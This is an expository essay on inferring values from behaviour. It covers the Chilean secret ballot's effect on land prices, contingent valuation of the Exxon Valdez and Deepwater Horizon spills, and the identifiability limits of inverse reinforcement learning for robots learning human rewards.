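In Baland and Robinson's model, a worker on an estate earns a surplus, R, over what he could earn by working for himself. Landlords have an economic reason to pay this surplus, since a worker with a good job to lose will work harder. A political party will pay p for a vote, in money or in favours. Voting for the party he prefers is worth s to the worker. If he leaves the estate, he gives up R, but he can vote as he likes and sell his vote to the party he favours. He will therefore stay and vote as he is told if

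R ≥ p + s

Suppose that R is 10, p is 2 and s is 5, all in the same units of yearly income. Leaving would cost the worker 10 and bring him 7, so he stays, and the landlord collects 2 for his vote without raising his pay. Because landlords compete to buy land, its price rises until it includes this income. If an estate has m workers on H hectares, and each produces f and earns w, a hectare is worth

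(f − w + p) × m / H

With a secret ballot, a party can't check whether it got the votes it paid for, so it stops paying and p disappears from the formula. If the estate keeps 20 such workers, its owner loses 40 a year. The workers gain 100 from being able to vote as they like, but their wages don't change. An observer who judged the reform by land prices and wages would record a loss of 40 and no gain. The parties save the 40 that the owner loses, so it isn't a loss to the country as a whole.

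The observer can't correct this by scaling up the fall in land prices. If R is 10 and p is 2, the landlord earns 2 from the vote and pays nothing extra for it, whether s is 0, 5 or 8. Someone who knew R and p could conclude only that s was at most 8.

### When the vote would affect wages

A smaller surplus may not secure the worker's vote. The landlord then has to add p + s − R to the worker's pay, which is worthwhile only if that amount is less than p. The table shows what happens when p is 2 and s is 5.

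| Worker's surplus (R) | Extra pay needed for his vote | Landlord's gain from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | None, so he leaves the vote alone |

In the middle row, the worker receives a compensating wage differential for giving up his vote. A secret ballot would lower his pay by 1, far less than the 5 that voting freely is worth to him. If he earned no surplus, the landlord would have to pay him 7 for a vote that sells for 2, so the landlord wouldn't try to control it.

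In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson develop a fuller model, in which controlling votes can raise wages even when the surplus is large. A worker fears dismissal less if it gives him back his vote, so the landlord must pay him more to keep him working equally hard. The raise is d(p + s), where d is how much the worker values next year's income relative to this year's, and he receives it only if the crop is good. If 80 percent of crops are good and d is 0.9, the extra pay averages 0.8 × 0.9 × 7, or about 5. A vote sells for only 2, so the landlord would do better to let the worker vote freely. If s were 0.5 instead of 5, the extra pay would average 1.8 and the landlord would keep 0.2. A secret ballot would then reduce wages by much more than land income. The simple model's result, that wages don't change, therefore depends on landlords not needing to pay more to keep workers motivated.

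Both models assume that workers can't borrow to buy land. A landlord pays each worker the surplus of 10 and gets back only 2 by selling the worker's vote, while a family farming its own plot wouldn't have to pay the surplus. If workers could borrow, the family could outbid the landlord by 8 for each worker's share of the land, and the estates would break up.

Some workers could also lose from the reform. Baland and Robinson's 2006 draft of *The Political Value of Land* predicts that landlords will hire fewer people once employing them no longer secures their votes. In the simple model, a worker who loses his place on the estate gives up the surplus of 10 and gains only the 5 from voting freely. The number of inquilinos fell by about 10 percent between 1955 and 1965, while the agricultural workforce grew by 32 percent. But the inquilino system may have been declining anyway, and censuses ten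 years apart can't separate that decline from the effect of the ballot.

### Farm prices before and after the reform

To test the model, Baland and Robinson went through the weekly property advertisements in *El Mercurio*, Chile's leading newspaper, from August 1956 to December 1960. They found 1,117 farms of more than 50 hectares whose advertisements gave the size, price and province. These were asking prices, and they had to estimate weekly inflation from annual figures to adjust them. Errors in these estimates would affect every province alike, so they are unlikely to explain why prices fell further in some provinces than in others.

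| Inquilinos' share of farm workers in the province | Average price per hectare before (pesos) | Average price per hectare after (pesos) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the national average | 83,000 | 66,000 | −20% |
| Above the national average | 207,000 | 127,000 | −39% |

The higher prices in the second row before the reform are weak evidence of vote income, because these provinces may also have better soil. Baland and Robinson therefore rely mainly on the change in prices. After adjusting for farm size, time trends and lasting differences between provinces, they estimated that land prices fell by a further 1.996 percent after the reform for each additional percentage point in the inquilinos' share of farm workers. That share averaged 12.4 percent, so they multiplied the two figures and concluded that political income had made up 24.8 percent of the value of land.

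Because the regression uses the logarithm of price, the exact figure is 22 percent. The standard error is about half the size of the estimate, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39 percent. Inquilinos' share varies only between provinces, of which Chile had 25, so the 1,117 farms provide less evidence than 1,117 independent observations would.

Both the 2006 draft and the 2011 version put the political share at 25 percent of land value. The published article, *The Political Value of Land* (Baland and Robinson, 2012), reports that the reform lowered land prices by about 26 percent in areas where relations between landlords and inquilinos predominated. This doesn't confirm the earlier figure, because it is the effect in the most affected areas rather than an average for Chile. The 2011 estimate implies a fall of about 30 percent in provinces with above-average shares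 of inquilinos. If these are the areas the article means, the published effect is slightly smaller than the 2011 one.

### Could votes have been worth that much?

Baland and Robinson compared their estimate with what parties had paid for votes in the cities. They adjusted 1915 prices of 40 and 100 pesos per vote for inflation and for the growth of the electorate, which made each vote less important. The resulting 1957 prices were 3,336 and 8,340 pesos, or 95 and 238 days' pay at the minimum farm wage. Chile held an average of 0.54 national elections a year, so at the lower price and 3 percent interest, permanent control of one vote was worth 0.54 × 3,336 / 0.03, or about 60,000 pesos.

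They applied these values to large farms in three provinces where landlords were especially powerful. The inquilinos' votes were worth 4 to 13 percent of a farm's value, or 7 to 26 percent with their wives' votes included. The votes of all the farm's workers, not counting their wives, were worth 10 to 41 percent.

These ranges include 25 percent only if landlords controlled many more votes than those of their inquilinos. An average large farm in the province of O'Higgins was worth about 27 million pesos and had 24 inquilinos. If control over these men alone accounted for a quarter of the farm's value, it would have been worth about 285,000 pesos per man, or 22 years' pay at the minimum wage. Baland and Robinson reply that landlords gained more than the price of a vote, including political office, social prestige, and influence over local roads and the rights of trade unions. This is plausible,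 but it changes what the estimate means. If political power helped landlords keep unions out and wages down, land prices may have fallen partly because buyers expected wages to rise soon.

### Other reasons for the fall

Buyers may have feared that the secret ballot would bring a left-wing government that would break up large estates. Chile did carry out a major land reform later, but Baland and Robinson argue that few people could have expected it in the late 1950s. The conservative Jorge Alessandri won the presidency in 1958, and share prices rose slightly afterwards. A 1962 law mainly redistributed abandoned state farms, and until July 1967 the government could not expropriate an estate merely because it was large. In *Can Land Reform Avoid a Left Turn?*, González (2013) likewise dates the main wave of Latin American land reforms to after 1961, when governments were responding to the political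 effects of the Cuban Revolution.

But landowners could have worried about their land without foreseeing a particular law. Alessandri beat the socialist Salvador Allende by only 33,416 votes out of more than 1.2 million, and another left-wing candidate took 41,304, more than that margin. Cuba's revolutionaries came to power in January 1959, almost two years before Baland and Robinson's data end. Share prices are also an imperfect guide to fears about land, since a government can seize estates without touching companies.

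Where prices fell is better evidence against this explanation. Fear of expropriation should lower the price of large estates everywhere, including the cattle-raising areas in the north and south that had few inquilinos. Across municipalities, the correlation between large estates and inquilinos was only 0.22. Yet prices fell most in the provinces with the most inquilinos. Land ownership also became more concentrated in nine provinces after the reform, although people who expected the government to seize large farms would have had little reason to assemble them.

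Lower inflation is another possible cause. Prices had risen by an average of 45 percent a year under the previous president, so many people may have bought land to protect their savings and then sold it when Alessandri brought inflation under control. Baland and Robinson admit that they can't rule this out. But they note that fewer farms came up for sale after the reform, and their figures imply a drop from about 27 advertisements a month to 17. To explain the results, a general sell-off would also have to have lowered prices most in the provinces with inquilinos. This could have happened if savers had preferred land near the capital, since Santiago and Valparaíso were among those provinces.

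Vote control probably explains part of the fall in land prices, because it explains both why voting changed and why prices fell more in some places than others. The 25 percent figure is much less certain.

### Learning what the right was worth

The workers' votes before 1958 were no better a guide to what they valued. When an inquilino voted Conservative, he showed that he would rather keep his home and job than vote as he pleased. An observer who didn't know about the landlord's threat would conclude that he liked the Conservatives. Anyone who infers a reward from the behaviour of people under threat can make the same mistake. Votes in a secret ballot are better evidence of which party a worker prefers, but not of how strongly, because he gives up no more by voting for one party than for another.

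Land prices can also mislead by rising when people lose a right. Baland and Robinson cite a study by Suresh Naidu, who found that land prices rose after Black citizens in the American South lost the vote in the 1890s. Prices rose there because of lower taxes on landowners rather than income from selling votes, but an observer who relied on land prices would still have counted the loss of the vote as an improvement.

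An analyst could learn more about s from workers who turned down a place on an estate. If a man gave up a surplus of 6 rather than vote as he was told, and a party would have paid 2 for his vote, voting freely was worth more than 4 to him. Comparing many refusals at estates with different surpluses would show how much this value varied between workers. The analyst would have to know what each man could have earned elsewhere, and that he refused the place because of his vote.

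## The Exxon Valdez oil spill and values that no purchase reveals

An inquilino who cared about his vote could show it by refusing a place on an estate, but someone in Ohio who cares about the coast of Alaska has no comparable choice to make. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, compares a study that put the loss to people who used the area for recreation at $4 million with a survey he led for the state of Alaska, which put the loss to the American public at about $3 billion. If both figures are right, nearly all of the harm was to something people valued without using it.

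### Why purchases can't reveal it

The economist John Krutilla drew attention to such values in a 1967 article, "Conservation Reconsidered". According to Resources for the Future's *"Conservation Reconsidered" Turns 50* (2017), most economists remember the article for its list of reasons why people value nature, which includes enjoying the existence of a unique landscape. Economists now call this non-use, passive-use or existence value, and it may not affect what people buy.

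Larson (1992), in *Can Nonuse Value Be Measured from Observable Behavior?*, gives the extreme case, a separable utility function:

u(x, z) = v[f(x), z]

Here x is everything a person buys, z is the state of the coast, and f(x) is her satisfaction from her purchases. Her utility v rises with both f(x) and z. She can choose x but not z, so the best she can do is make f(x) as large as her budget allows. The state of the coast therefore has no effect on what she buys.

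Suppose she divides an income of 30,000 dollars between food and everything else, and her utility is

u = 0.3 ln(food) + 0.7 ln(everything else) + cz

where z is 1 if the coast is clean and 0 if it is covered in oil, and c measures how much she cares. She spends 30 percent of her income on food whatever c is, and whether or not a tanker hits a reef. The most she would pay to keep the coast clean, W, solves

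ln(30,000 − W) + c = ln(30,000)

so W is 30,000 × (1 − exp(−c)). If c is 0, she would pay nothing. If c is 0.001 she would pay 30 dollars, and if it is 0.01 she would pay about 300. Three people with these values would buy exactly the same things at any prices, so unlimited data on their shopping could not tell them apart.

The problem doesn't go away if the coast affects some purchases. Perhaps people buy less Alaskan salmon after a spill. An analyst can fit a utility function to this behaviour, but adding any term that depends only on z will fit equally well, because it raises the utility of every basket by the same amount. The salmon shows that people noticed the spill, and leaves the total value open. (An analyst who infers a reward from demonstrations has the same difficulty with a feature that never varies in them.)

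Economists usually get round this with an assumption called weak complementarity, which the Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler introduced. They link the coast to something people buy, such as trips there, and assume that anyone who takes no trips doesn't care what state the coast is in. The value of keeping the coast clean is then the area between the demand curves for trips to a clean coast and to an oiled one, above the price of a trip. Suppose a trip costs 100 dollars. A visitor takes four trips a year if the coast is clean, and would stop going if the price reached 300 dollars. If the coast is oiled, she takes two, and would stop at 200 dollars. With straight demand curves, her trips are worth 400 dollars more than she pays for them when the coast is clean (half of 200 × 4) and 100 dollars more when it is oiled (half of 100 × 2), so her loss from the spill is 300 dollars a year.

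The assumption sets non-use value to zero, so under it the woman in Ohio who never goes to Alaska loses nothing. That may be reasonable for a municipal swimming pool, but for Prince William Sound it assumes the answer to the question being studied. Larson suggests other assumptions that would allow a positive non-use value, and observes that they could yield any figure a survey could. He considers this an advantage because analysts can then check the two methods against each other. However, the figure also depends heavily on which assumption the analyst picks.

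### Asking households to vote

In 1989 an American court ruled that the public could claim compensation for lost passive use, so Alaska commissioned a contingent valuation study, which asks people what they would pay for a change described in a questionnaire. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, as they report in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. Interviewers visited a random sample of American homes and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75.2 percent.

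Interviewers spent nearly half of each 40-minute interview explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another one. They told respondents that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no bird species was in danger of extinction, and that scientists expected the populations to recover within three to five years. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the sound for ten years. Interviewers asked respondents whether they would vote for the plan if their household had to pay a one-off federal tax. The share who said yes was 67 percent at 10 dollars, 52 percent at 30 dollars, 51 percent at 60 dollars and 34 percent at 120 dollars.

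Everyone then answered a second question, with a higher tax if they had said yes and a lower one if they had said no. Someone who accepted a tax of 30 dollars but refused one of 60 presumably values the plan at between 30 and 60 dollars. Carson and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to these ranges and estimated a median of 30 dollars and a mean of 97. They multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households to get 2.8 billion dollars.

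The median is an odd basis for a total, because the sum of everyone's willingness to pay depends on the mean. The median gives the highest tax that would win a majority. Carson and colleagues chose it partly because the mean is very sensitive to a few large values. Even when they counted only the lowest amount consistent with each person's answers, the mean was $53.60, which gives a total of $4.87 billion. About $22 of that mean comes from the 9 percent of people who would apparently pay more than $250.

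The researchers made other cautious choices, such as counting "not sure" as a no and leaving out photographs of oiled birds. Some no votes also reflected a view about who should pay. Almost 18 percent of respondents volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should, and they were much less willing to pay themselves. Adjusting for this would raise the median to 37 dollars.

Exxon settled for 1 billion dollars, on top of the more than 2 billion it had spent on cleaning up. The settlement doesn't confirm the survey's figure, because the outcome of a trial would also have depended on whether maritime law limited Exxon's liability.

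### The Deepwater Horizon survey

In 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico released about 134 million gallons of oil, according to a judge's estimate. The federal government commissioned a similar survey, in which interviewers questioned 3,656 adults in 2013 and 2014, with a response rate of 48 percent. Some respondents heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The table shows how many respondents would vote for a programme to prevent another such spill.

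| One-off tax | Yes votes, shorter list of harms | Yes votes, longer list |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52% | 58% |
| $65 | 44% | 49% |
| $135 | 36% | 38% |
| $265 | 28% | 35% |
| $435 | 24% | 28% |

The economists estimated that households were willing to pay, on average, at least 136 dollars for the shorter list and 153 for the longer one. Multiplying 153 dollars by 112.6 million households gave a total of 17.2 billion. The 2.8 billion for Exxon Valdez came from a median, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. The median here is between 15 and 65 dollars, which would give a total of between 1.7 and 7.3 billion.

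Support falls as the tax rises and is higher for the longer list at every tax, as we would expect if people weighed both the tax and the list. But the true average is at least 153 dollars only if people meant what they said. About 122 of those dollars come from the 28 percent who said yes to a tax of 435 dollars, and raising the tax 29-fold cut support only by about half. If many of those people would have said yes to any amount, the true average could be far lower.

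### Answers that barely respond to the size of the damage

Alaska paid for Carson's study, and Exxon paid for research that criticised such surveys. Jerry Hausman edited a 1993 volume of that research, and he and Peter Diamond then set out the main objection for a wider audience in *Contingent Valuation* (Diamond and Hausman, 1994). They concentrate on the embedding effect, in which people offer similar amounts for things that ought to differ in value. In the best-known example, shoppers would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. Perhaps they were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, so the number of birds hardly mattered.

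Carson replies that the questionnaire also described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so people could reasonably have thought both losses were small. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study with losses of 1 and 10 percent, people would pay considerably more to prevent the larger one. Carson also counts 30 comparisons in which the amount people would pay rose with the size of the good. In two large surveys, one in the United States and one in Australia, that amount almost doubled.

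A rise of any size passes this kind of test. In the Deepwater Horizon survey, listing five more kinds of harm added 17 dollars, about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference. The economists' formal tests confirmed that people responded to the longer list, but they can't show whether 17 dollars was the right amount.

Diamond and Hausman therefore ask for an adding-up test. Suppose one group of households would pay $40 to protect a bay, and another would pay $50 to protect that bay and a second one. A third group, who have already paid for and received protection of the first bay, should be willing to pay $10 for the second. If they would pay $35 instead, the two bays are worth $75 when valued separately but $50 when valued together, and a court could award either figure depending on how the lawyers divided up the coast. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed the test.

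Carson objects that the third group has to imagine it has bought something it hasn't, and notes that students also fail the test with coffee and pizza. If so, the inconsistency isn't limited to surveys, but this does little to help a court that needs one figure. Economists still disagree about the test. Whitehead (2024) admits one mistake in his criticism of an adding-up study by Desvousges, Mathews and Train, but says that correcting it doesn't change his conclusions.

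### Hypothetical and real payments

The other main objection is hypothetical bias, the tendency to promise more than one would pay. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the federal rules on damages from oil spills, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to assess the method. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) accept that passive-use losses are real and have "few or no overt behavioral consequences", but they expect surveys to exaggerate these losses. In Norway, for example, people said they would pay more to join an environmental organisation than they actually paid when given the chance.

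The panel nevertheless concluded that a survey could be reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point if it met strict conditions. Researchers should interview a random sample, preferably face to face, and describe the damage accurately. They should ask for a vote on a specific payment, because a respondent who can name any sum may name a large one to make a point. They should remind people of similar unharmed places and of other uses for their money, let them decline to vote, and ask why they voted as they did. The panel would treat a survey as unreliable if the answers didn't vary enough with the scale of the damage.

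Hausman was not persuaded, and argued in *Contingent Valuation* (2012) that three problems remained: hypothetical bias, the embedding effect, and the large gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. Until researchers solve them, he wants surveys to have "zero weight in public decision-making". According to the OECD's summary of his view, respondents "invent their answers on the fly" and experts should set the values instead.

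Carson, writing in the same journal issue, replies that without surveys, non-use value will usually count as zero, which is unlikely to be right. He points out that the gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up also appears in real markets, and that theory predicts a large gap for public goods with no close substitute. He addresses hypothetical bias by citing a review of experiments in which the typical hypothetical offer was 1.35 times the real one. The experimenters had told participants that their answers would have no effect, whereas a good survey tells people that the government may act on the results and make everyone pay. People then do best to answer truthfully about whether they want the programme at the stated tax.

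This reasoning doesn't apply to questions about donations. A respondent who wants the coast protected has a reason to promise a gift and then leave the giving to others, because the promise may help get a fundraising campaign started. This may partly explain the Norwegian result.

Carson also reports 616 comparisons between survey values and values inferred from behaviour, in which the survey value was on average 0.89 times the behavioural one. These comparisons concern things people use, such as fishing sites. They offer some reassurance by showing that people can answer questions about money sensibly, but nobody can make the same comparison for non-use value, because there is no behavioural figure to compare with.

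Binding votes come closer to revealing these values. Vossler and Watson (2013) surveyed voters about a local property tax surcharge for conservation and compared their answers with the result of a referendum on it. The survey predicted too few yes votes, but the difference disappeared among respondents who thought their answers might influence policy. *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda* also compares survey choices with a later binding vote and reports no sign of hypothetical bias. However, local voters may use the land that such measures protect, so their votes mix use and non-use value.

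Recent field studies have worked on the wording and incentives of the questions. *Beyond the single binary choice format for eliciting willingness to accept* (Fanghella, Fezzi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether different ways of asking about compensation for onshore wind farms give similar values. Agreement between formats would be encouraging, but every format could share the same bias. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (2026) field-tested a method meant to give people a reason to answer truthfully about a public good. Neither approach replaces comparing the answers with binding votes or payments.

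### Telling a weak value from a weak trace

A sceptic can accept the argument about separable utility and still doubt that the woman in Ohio lost anything, because her purchases are as compatible with a value of zero as with a value of 300 dollars. She can say she cares without paying anything. She may have had no figure in mind until an interviewer spent 20 minutes telling her about seabirds, and she might offer a similar sum for a polluted river or a threatened forest. Arrow and colleagues doubted that an average household would pay even 5 dollars for each such cause, because the total could take up much of its income.

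Larson takes the doubt further by asking whether the spill can meaningfully have made someone worse off if it changed neither what she bought nor how she spent her time. He adds that someone whose concern had no effect on her time wouldn't stop to answer a survey about it. This is a serious objection to values that would never affect any choice, but a weaker one to values that would affect a choice if a suitable one came along. Few people ever get the chance to pay for a clean Alaskan coast. Many people also thought of the spill without being prompted. When Alaska's survey asked about major environmental accidents caused by humans, 52 percent of respondents named the spill before they knew what the survey was about.

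The useful evidence comes from situations in which people can give something up to protect what they value. Donations are the most obvious example, but people who care may not donate. Suppose 100 million households each value the coast at 30 dollars, and protecting it would cost 20 dollars each. Every household would gain from a 20-dollar tax that funded the protection. But a single gift of 20 dollars pays for only a hundred-millionth of the work, so a household that cares only about the coast keeps its money. Donations can also overstate how much people value the coast, because some people may give for the pleasure of giving, known as warm glow. Researchers can test for warm glow by changing how many birds each dollar saves, which should affect how much donors give if they care about the birds but may not if they want the warm glow.

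Votes avoid the free-rider problem because everyone pays if the measure passes, but they are a poor test of sincerity. If one vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the result, an insincere yes to a 30-dollar tax costs the voter 0.03 cents on average. Survey results might therefore match referendum results because people like to express approval in both. Researchers could instead ask 100 households to vote on whether each must pay 30 dollars, then apply one randomly drawn ballot to all of them. An insincere yes would then cost 30 cents on average, or 1,000 times as much. But 3,000 dollars won't protect Prince William Sound, so the method suits small projects better than the large losses that end up in court.

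Arrow and colleagues describe an experiment on two Montana rivers that gives some idea of how real payments compare with stated ones. John Duffield and David Patterson asked one group whether they would contribute money to maintain the flow of rivers where two rare species of fish spawn, and asked a similar group for actual money. Fewer people gave than said they would, but those who gave paid about as much as the others had promised. Duffield and Patterson believed that most of the value came from passive use, and some people did pay for fish they would probably never see.

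## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A robot that learns by watching people can miss a value in the same way as an economist who studies shopping. In the Alaskan coast example, three people who cared about the coast to different degrees bought the same things. Suppose a household robot watches its owner, Alice, cross rooms where no route passes a vase. She walks the same way whether she treasures her vases or hardly notices them. The vase comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which is about the damage a robot can do when its designers forget to mention something.

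### A weight that drops out

Suppose Alice's reward for a route is

reward = a × speed + c × vase left intact

Speed is the number of steps the route saves compared with the slowest one, and "vase left intact" is 1 if the vase survives and 0 if it breaks. If a is 1, c is the number of extra steps she would walk to save the vase. In the logit model with b = 1, the probability that she takes route A rather than route B depends only on the difference between their rewards, which is

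a × difference in speed + c × difference in vase left intact

The vase survives on every route, so the last difference is always zero and c drops out of the calculation. If route A is one step shorter, she takes it 73 percent of the time whether c is 0, 5 or 500. The likelihood (the probability of the whole record for given weights) is therefore the same for every value of c.

The fitting program will still output an estimate of c. It often starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each weight is before any data, and a common choice is a bell curve centred on zero. If the prior treats a and c as unrelated, the curve for c is unchanged even after ten million demonstrations, and the best estimate is zero. The developer then puts the robot in a room where the shortest route crosses the vase and the detour takes one more step. The robot breaks the vase to save that step, and would do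 so for any estimate below 1, even if Alice would have walked 20 extra steps to avoid breaking it.

How much Alice cares about a vase is easier to measure than how much people care about the Alaskan coast, because the developer can put a vase in her way. If she takes the detour half the time when it adds five steps, c is 5. But the developer can run this test only if someone has thought that vases might matter to her.

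### Imprecise estimates and missing ones

An estimate can be poor because the data are few or because they contain nothing relevant. Each choice in which the vase is at stake and Alice is close to undecided adds about 1/4 to the statistical information about c, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total. If she makes n choices and the vase is at stake in a share s of them, the total is ns/4 and the standard error is

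2 / √(ns)

This assumes that the analyst already knows a. With 10,000 choices, the standard error is 0.02 if the vase is always at stake and 0.2 if it is at stake in 1 percent of them. In the second case, the analyst would need a million choices to get back to 0.02. If s is zero, no amount of data will help.

Strong feelings also make c hard to measure. If Alice avoids the vase 99 times out of 100, each choice adds about 0.01 to the information, so the standard error is five times as large as when she is undecided. If she avoids it every time, the analyst learns that c is well above the length of the detour but not how far above.

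The weights on two features are also hard to estimate when the features vary together. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) developed a method that learns how much weight people give to several values, and tested it on simulated route choices in a road network inspired by Shanghai's. Correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn. In Alice's case, suppose the routes that pass a vase nearly always cross a rug too, so that the two features have a correlation of 0.99. If the analyst has to estimate both weights, the standard error of each is about seven times as large, or 0.14 instead of 0.02. If the correlation is exactly 1, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. The method also needs a list of the relevant values in advance, so it can't discover that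 Alice cares about something the list omits.

A developer can change the prior to check whether an estimate comes from the demonstrations. If she moves the prior's centre from 0 to 10 and the estimate of c also moves to 10, the estimate came from the prior.

### Different rewards that fit the same behaviour

Even if the developer adds vases to every room, the demonstrations may still not show whether Alice dislikes the moment a vase breaks or living with a broken one. Suppose she loses 1 for every day a vase stays broken, starting the day after it breaks, and discounts each day by a further factor of 0.9. Her total loss is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 9. If she instead loses 9 at the moment a vase breaks and nothing afterwards, she will take the same detours, as long as nobody can mend a vase.

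This is an example of potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. They showed that an analyst can choose any number Φ for each state of the world and add a term to the reward without changing which behaviour is best:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. The formula adds an amount on entering a state and subtracts the same amount, after discounting, on leaving it, so every course of action from the same starting point gains or loses the same total. If Φ is −10 for a room with a broken vase and 0 otherwise, the formula turns the daily loss of 1 into the single loss of 9.

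Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 article on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) had already noted an extreme case: a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much is missing when people choose by the logit rule. If the analyst knows the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s, the rewards that fit are all those of the form

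reward(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(next state)

where λ sets how random the choices are and v(s) can be any number for each state. In a room with 100 squares and four moves from each, the analyst wants 400 rewards. The probabilities of the four moves must add up to 1, so they supply only 300 independent facts, and one number per square remains free.

If v is zero everywhere, the reward for each action is λ times the logarithm of how often Alice takes it. This describes someone who never looks ahead and enjoys every step of her usual route, which is an absurd description of Alice but good enough for many purposes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that every reward that fits her behaviour gives the same difference in value between two courses of action, as long as the discount factor and the consequences of each action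 stay the same.

The choice between the two rewards matters once conditions change, which is when developers most need the reward. If someone invents a good glue, a robot that counts the daily loss will mend the vase, while one that counts only the breakage has no reason to. If the robots are less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5, the daily losses add up to only 1, so the first robot would break a vase to avoid a five-step detour and the second would still take the detour.

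Economists face the same gap, because their standard model of choices over time is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL, as Kang proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026). They usually close it by fixing the reward of one action, often setting "do nothing" to zero in every state. For Alice, this would mean that she doesn't mind sitting beside a broken vase, so the method would attribute the entire loss to the breakage. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows other ways of fixing the reward. For example, a researcher can use records of how patients did under standard care to set the average reward in each state of health. This is better than picking zero for convenience, but it needs outcome data that the record of choices doesn't contain.

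Even a slight confusion between what people want and what leads to it can have serious consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a large reward M for reaching the real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can reach the goal again. The estimated reward wrongly gives a little credit for a stepping stone on the way, and the agent can earn an average of M/20 per step by staying there. If the wait after reaching the goal lasts about 100 steps, pursuing the goal earns only about M/100 per step, so the agent never goes beyond the stepping stone.

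### Values and planning errors

So far Alice has acted sensibly apart from some randomness. Suppose the developer now watches her walk through rooms full of vases and sees her break several. She may not care about them. She may care but be short-sighted, or believe they're plastic.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which stands for everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases, so her behaviour is p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. If Alice always walks round vases, she may value them and plan well, want them broken and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would serve her, or want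 nothing and walk that way regardless. Watching her in more rooms doesn't help, because each of these explanations can predict everything she does in every room.

Choosing the simplest account of Alice's behaviour would not lead the developer to the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, the account in which Alice has a perverse planner and the opposite reward is about as simple as the sensible one, because a program can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs. An account in which she wants nothing is simpler still, because it needs only a list of what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if the developer assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever the robot does, some reward that fits Alice's behaviour will make its shortfall at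 least half as large as the worst possible one.

The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would work this way. A more practical objection is that people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. They accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that a robot would need a source for those assumptions other than the behaviour it observes.

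Economists make such assumptions too. Gao and colleagues, for example, treated choices made after the Chinese government published its pollution readings as a better guide to what people wanted than earlier choices. That is reasonable, but they could not have inferred it from the wage data.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) builds assumptions of this kind into the model. Its method infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together from how someone moves around a simple grid. If Alice walks straight into a vase behind a door, the method can allow for the possibility that she didn't know it was there. A few actions often fit several explanations, so it estimates how plausible each one is instead of choosing one. The researchers tested the method by asking people to interpret the same movements and comparing their answers with its results. Agreement with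 human observers is a sensible standard, though the observers may share a mistake about Alice.

### A slightly wrong model of the person

Developers can't describe human planning exactly, so it matters how much a small error changes the reward they infer. In the example of the broken vase, a 1 percent error in the discount factor doubles the estimated daily loss. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.99 and she loses 1 for each day a vase stays broken, which adds up to 99 after discounting. The analyst sees her make detours worth 99 but believes her discount factor is 0.98. A daily loss of 1 would then add up to only 49, so he concludes that she loses about 2 a day.

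Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that the worst case is much worse than this. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all possible courses of action in the same order. If the analyst is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what each action leads to, no standard method can guarantee a distance below 0.5, where the two rewards are almost unrelated. This is because shaping can add an arbitrarily large potential Φ, which cancels out only at exactly the right discount factor. If Φ is a million, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor leaves a remainder of 10,000, which can outweigh everything Alice cares about.

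An error in b is harmless by this measure, because it only multiplies every estimated reward by the same number, which doesn't change the ranking of courses of action.

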